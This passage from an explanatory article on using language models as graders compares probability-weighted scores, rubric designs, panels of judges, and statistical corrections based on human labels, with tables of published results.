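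G-Eval, a grading method that Yang Liu and colleagues published in 2023, used an early form of this average. The judge may also give some probability to tokens that aren't scores, and then the scores' probabilities don't add up to 1. If 5% goes to other tokens in the first example, the 8 and the 9 keep 57% and 38%, and the weighted sum is 7.98. Dividing by 0.95 brings it back to 8.4. (Some models also write 10 as two tokens, a 1 and a 0, so the software has to tell a 10 from a 1.)

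Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested the average with GPT-4o and three small open models on a scale of 1 to 9. They used pairs of answers with a known human preference and counted a tie as half right. The average beat the most likely score in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, format, prompt and question group. The table shows accuracy on 1,132 MT-Bench pairs on which all the human raters agreed, so these pairs are probably easier than most.

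| Judge | Most likely score, explanation first | Average, explanation first | Most likely score, no explanation | Average, no explanation | Picking a winner, explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 83.6% | 80.5% | 83.2% | 87.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.9% | 78.7% | 71.9% | 81.5% | 80.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.5% | 62.6% | 66.2% | 74.0% | 73.5% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 72.5% | 72.1% | 73.5% | 81.6% | 75.4% |

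The last column also uses probabilities averaged over both orders of the answers. GPT-4o was still more accurate when it compared answers than when it scored them singly. The three small judges did at least as well with averaged single scores if they gave no explanation first. In a third format, where the judge scored both answers in one prompt, averaging hardly changed accuracy, which went from 86.2% to 86.3% for GPT-4o.

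Using a judge's average score instead of its most likely score made single-answer grading more accurate, and nearly all of the gain came from breaking ties. When GPT-4o graded RewardBench answers without explanations, its most likely scores tied in 17% of pairs, and its average scores favoured the better answer in 72% of those. Because a tie earns half credit, breaking these ties adds about 3.7 percentage points of the total gain of 4.0. For Llama, the same calculation gives 6.7 of 7.1 points. A finer scale did not reduce ties. On a 99-point scale, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied in 20% of pairs.

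When a judge writes an explanation before its score, as MT-Bench's prompt requires, its probabilities are spread over a narrower range of scores because the score follows from the reasoning already written. On MT-Bench, the typical standard deviation of GPT-4o's possible scores fell from 0.93 points to 0.33. When judges scored one answer or two together, the average of their possible scores was more accurate without an explanation in 30 of 40 cases. Small judges that had to pick a winner were usually more accurate with one.

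Wang, Zhang and Choi also tried lowering an answer's average score when the judge gave some probability to much lower scores. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench from 88.0% to 88.4% and made almost no difference on MT-Bench.

### When the probabilities are hidden

Many commercial services don't show token probabilities. Evaluators can instead grade each answer several times at a temperature above 0 and average the scores, but this takes many more calls. In the example above, the gap between 8.4 and 8.1 exceeds its 95% margin of error only after about 14 gradings of each answer, whereas one grading is enough to show the gap when token probabilities are available.

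Repeated grading has one advantage over reading the score probabilities after a single explanation, because the judge writes a new explanation each time and the average reflects several lines of reasoning. Averaging four gradings would cut the 0.6 points of noise in Yagubyan's scores to 0.3, and averaging sixteen would cut it to 0.15.

### What TrustJudge adds

The scoring method in *TrustJudge*, by Wang and colleagues, combines the average with a finer scale of 100 points instead of 5. Software rescales the probabilities of the scores to add up to 1, uses them to weight the average and converts the result to the 5-point scale. The table shows the conflict ratio, which counts every mismatch between scores and pairwise verdicts, including ties.

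| Judge | Ordinary score | G-Eval-style average | TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.32% | 15.77% | 14.89% |
| GPT-4o | 27.95% | 23.18% | 22.60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.73% | 25.31% | 23.75% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.65% | 29.50% | 29.15% |

For Llama 3.1 70B, the older kind of average already achieves about 90% of the reduction. A separate test of the components suggests the finer scale has a small effect. Adding it to the rescaled average lowered the ratio by 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points for three judges and raised it by 0.9 points for Llama 3.1 70B.

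Breaking tied scores at random could also lower the ratio from 23.32% to 14.89% if enough of the conflicts came from ties, so the drop doesn't prove that the new scores are more informative. Wang and colleagues also checked which score was closer to a human-reviewed reference. TrustJudge's was closer than the ordinary score in 45% to 57% of cases, depending on the judge and the scale, which is at best slightly more than half. The 72% accuracy on GPT-4o's tied pairs is stronger evidence that averages recover real differences.

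The published formula applies an exponential to each score's probability before rescaling. Taken literally, this would flatten the probabilities so much that the 8.4 in the first example would become 5.8 on a ten-point scale. But the accompanying text describes first converting the probabilities to logits, which are their logarithms up to a constant. With that step, the formula gives the ordinary average.

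### Simple and elaborate rubrics

An average can't help much if the judge has a poor idea of what a 3 or an 8 should look like. A rubric, which describes what earns each score, addresses severity and some systematic errors. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research institute RAND, compared five ways to use one:

- **Single rubric:** the judge gets the whole rubric and grades the answer in one call.
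- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- **List of items:** the judge checks each required item in a separate call, and the score is the number of items present.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model splits the rubric into weighted sub-criteria, with weights tuned on 85 synthetic examples.
- **Prompt optimisation:** a program called DSPy searches for the prompt with the lowest error on synthetic examples.

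The four tasks were grading 235 school essays, 596 responses to harmful requests, 48 long biology answers, and 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA through a company's software. Experts had already scored every item. The table shows GPT-4.1's average distance from the expert score as a percentage of the scale. On the DNA task's scale of 0 to 6, an error of 3.8% is about a quarter of a point.

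| Task | Single rubric | Metaprompting | Items or sub-criteria | Prompt optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 13.4% | 13.1% | 13.6% | 20.2% |
| Harmful requests | 9.8% | 43.6% | 23.5% | 46.9% |
| Biology | 12.0% | 12.9% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| DNA orders | 3.8% | 13.3% | 8.6% | 18.8% |

The fourth column shows sub-criteria for the first two tasks and lists of items for the other two. Across the five judges and four tasks, the single rubric had the lowest or tied-lowest error in 15 of 20 combinations. The main exception was biology, where the rubrics had up to 22 items. The three smaller judges did better there when they graded one item at a time, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%.

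Some of the worst results seem to come from broken prompts. With the optimised prompt, four different judges had the same error on the DNA task, 18.8%. This would happen if all four gave every record the same score. Dev and colleagues suggest instead that the optimiser fitted its synthetic examples too closely.

The 9 to 25 percentage point cut in error that the report credits to a single rubric comes from using stronger models. The judges used for comparison, GPT-4.1 nano and an older model called Prometheus, also used a single rubric. The tests favour a simple rubric over an elaborate one, but because none of them left out the rubric, they don't show how much adding a rubric would improve MT-Bench's prompt.

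Grading 47 essays with GPT-4.1 and a single rubric cost about $0.19 and took 10 seconds. A non-expert paid $60 an hour took five hours, cost $300, and was slightly less accurate. At an online crowd-work platform's pay rates, the person would still cost about 400 times as much as GPT-4.1. These estimates leave out the cost of the expert scores needed to check the judge, and Dev and colleagues didn't price the other four methods. Checking items separately must cost more than making a single call, since an answer with 22 items needs 22 calls.

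### Panels of judges

Averaging the scores of several judges reduces errors that only one of them makes. If one judge in five adds half a point to its own model's answers, the panel's average for those answers rises by only 0.1. A panel also evens out differences in how strictly judges grade, if every judge grades every answer.

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing GPT-4 as the judge with a panel of three models from different companies, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Cohere's Command R. The panel cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 Turbo at the time. For questions with a reference answer, each judge marked an answer right or wrong and the majority decided. The table shows agreement with human marks (kappa) on three sets of factual questions.

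| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best member of the panel | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel clearly beat GPT-4 on Natural Questions but always performed similarly to its best member. Much of its lead over GPT-4 came from the prompt, since GPT-4's kappa rose to 0.725 when Verga and colleagues told it not to overthink the question. The stronger argument for the panel is that its best member varied between datasets, so using a panel avoids having to know in advance which judge to choose.

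The panel also ranked nine chat models from pairwise verdicts. Its ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.778 with Chatbot Arena's, compared with 0.667 for GPT-4's ranking, so the panel put two more of the 36 pairs of models in the same order as Chatbot Arena. On another set of questions, the panel's errors in measuring models' accuracy varied less from model to model than any single judge's did. The study didn't test scores from 1 to 10.

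Errors that the judges share limit what a panel can do. If k judges each have errors with the same standard deviation, and any two judges' errors have a correlation of r, then

error of the panel = error of one judge × √((1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k)

Averaging the scores of three judges with independent errors cuts the error to 58% of a single judge's. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging three scores cuts it only to 82%, and adding more judges can't bring it below 71%. In Yang, Hou and Yang's 2026 tests, groups of different judges did worse than they would have with independent errors, which suggests that this limit matters in practice. Most of the judges in *JuStRank* overrated the same model, Athene-70B, and averaging their scores wouldn't correct that.

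On a ten-point scale, a plain average also gives more influence to judges that spread their scores widely. In Zhu and colleagues' MT-Bench scores, Qwen's averages for the five models were so close together that Qwen would barely affect a panel's ranking. Rescaling every judge's scores to the same spread, as WMT did with its human raters, would give Qwen equal influence but also magnify the noise in its scores.

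### Correcting a result with human labels

Human ratings of a small sample can reveal errors that a whole panel shares. The simplest case is a judge that marks answers as good or bad. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

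corrected share = (share the judge passes + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of good answers the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers it rejects. The judge from the earlier example passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, so its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.7. If it passes 72% of a model's answers, the corrected share is (0.72 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 70%. If it passes 66% of another model's answers, the corrected share is 60%. The correction restores the 10-point gap between the two models, which the judge's errors had reduced to 6 points.

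This correction widens the margin of error, because sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Suppose this judge marks 1,000 answers, and people label 100 good answers and 100 bad ones to measure its errors. The corrected 70% then has a 95% margin of error of about ±9 percentage points. If people instead rated 200 of the model's answers without using the judge, the margin would be about ±6 points.

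Lee and colleagues calculated that a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers, and can mark an unlimited number of them, must be right more than about 85% of the time to beat the same number of human ratings. None of seven judges reached the required accuracy on a set of Chatbot Arena comparisons, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini reached it on easier comparisons from AlpacaEval.

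### Correcting an average score

Prediction-powered inference is another way to use the labels, and it works directly on averages of scores from 1 to 10:

corrected average = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the sample)

Suppose people give 100 of a model's 1,000 answers an average score of 7.1, while the judge's average is 7.8 for those 100 and 7.9 for all 1,000. With λ = 1, the corrected average is 7.1 + (7.9 − 7.8) = 7.2. This removes the judge's severity towards that model's answers, along with any other error in its average. A refined version, PPI++, chooses λ to make the result as precise as possible. When the judge's scores carry little information, λ falls towards 0 and the result approaches the human average.

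The judge therefore adds more when its scores follow human scores more closely within the sample. If human scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, 100 of them alone give a margin of ±0.39. With the best λ and a very large number of judged answers, the margin narrows to ±0.34 if the correlation between judge and human scores is 0.5, and to ±0.24 if it is 0.8.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the conditions under which prediction-powered estimates are more precise than Rogan and Gladen's formula. But the two corrections rest on different assumptions. Prediction-powered inference needs the labelled answers to be typical of all the answers being graded. If 25% of the labelled answers are good but 50% of all the answers are, the judge in the example passes 45% of the labelled answers and 60% of all the answers. With λ = 1,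 the prediction-powered estimate is 25% + (60% − 45%) = 40%, ten percentage points too low. Rogan and Gladen's formula still gives 50%, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. A judge that is more lenient towards long answers breaks this assumption if the answers in the two sets differ in length.

Lee and colleagues also extended their formula to rating scales, using a table of how often the judge gives each score for every score people give. For a ten-point scale, the table needs 100 entries, and there may be too few labelled answers with rare scores to fill in all of them. In a simulation with six grades, the judge gave too many middling grades, and the correction moved the counts of five of the six grades closer to the truth. But the true average grade and the judge's uncorrected average were both 3.55, because the errors at the two ends of the scale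 cancelled out.

### When correction makes a comparison worse

Measuring a judge's errors once and applying the same correction to every model can save money, but it can also produce badly wrong estimates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) demonstrates this with Mistral Large as the judge. It marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B to exam questions with known solutions, so the estimates could be checked. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points.

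| Subject | True lead | Raw marks | One correction for both models | Separate corrections | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind Qwen, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's good answers from its bad ones. The judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for Gemma, compared with 1.38 for Qwen. The formula divides by this sum minus 1, so a sum near 1 magnifies any error in the correction. Separate corrections gave an interval from −64 to +53, which is too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly ranked Gemma first but overestimated its lead.

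Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, and making weaker claims when their sum is low or differs between models. A shared correction can be wrong even when the judge passes this check. In mathematics, the judge's accuracy showed no statistically clear difference between the models, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a clear lead that didn't exist.

Correction can hurt a ranking even when each model has its own labels. Lee and colleagues ranked six models by win rate on Chatbot Arena data, using 10% of the human votes for the correction. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw win rates never reproduced the human ranking exactly, while the corrected ones did in 37% of random splits. With GPT-4.1, the raw win rates reproduced it in 86% of splits and the corrected ones in 46%. GPT-4.1's errors biased the win rates but mostly left the models in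 the right order, so the correction mainly added noise to the ranking.

All of these corrections assume that the human labels are correct. If the raters share the judge's bias toward long answers, the correction will leave that bias in place. The labelled sample also has to include the kinds of answers that matter. The method in *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which aims to reduce judges' systematic bias, may not work for groups that are missing from the labelled data.
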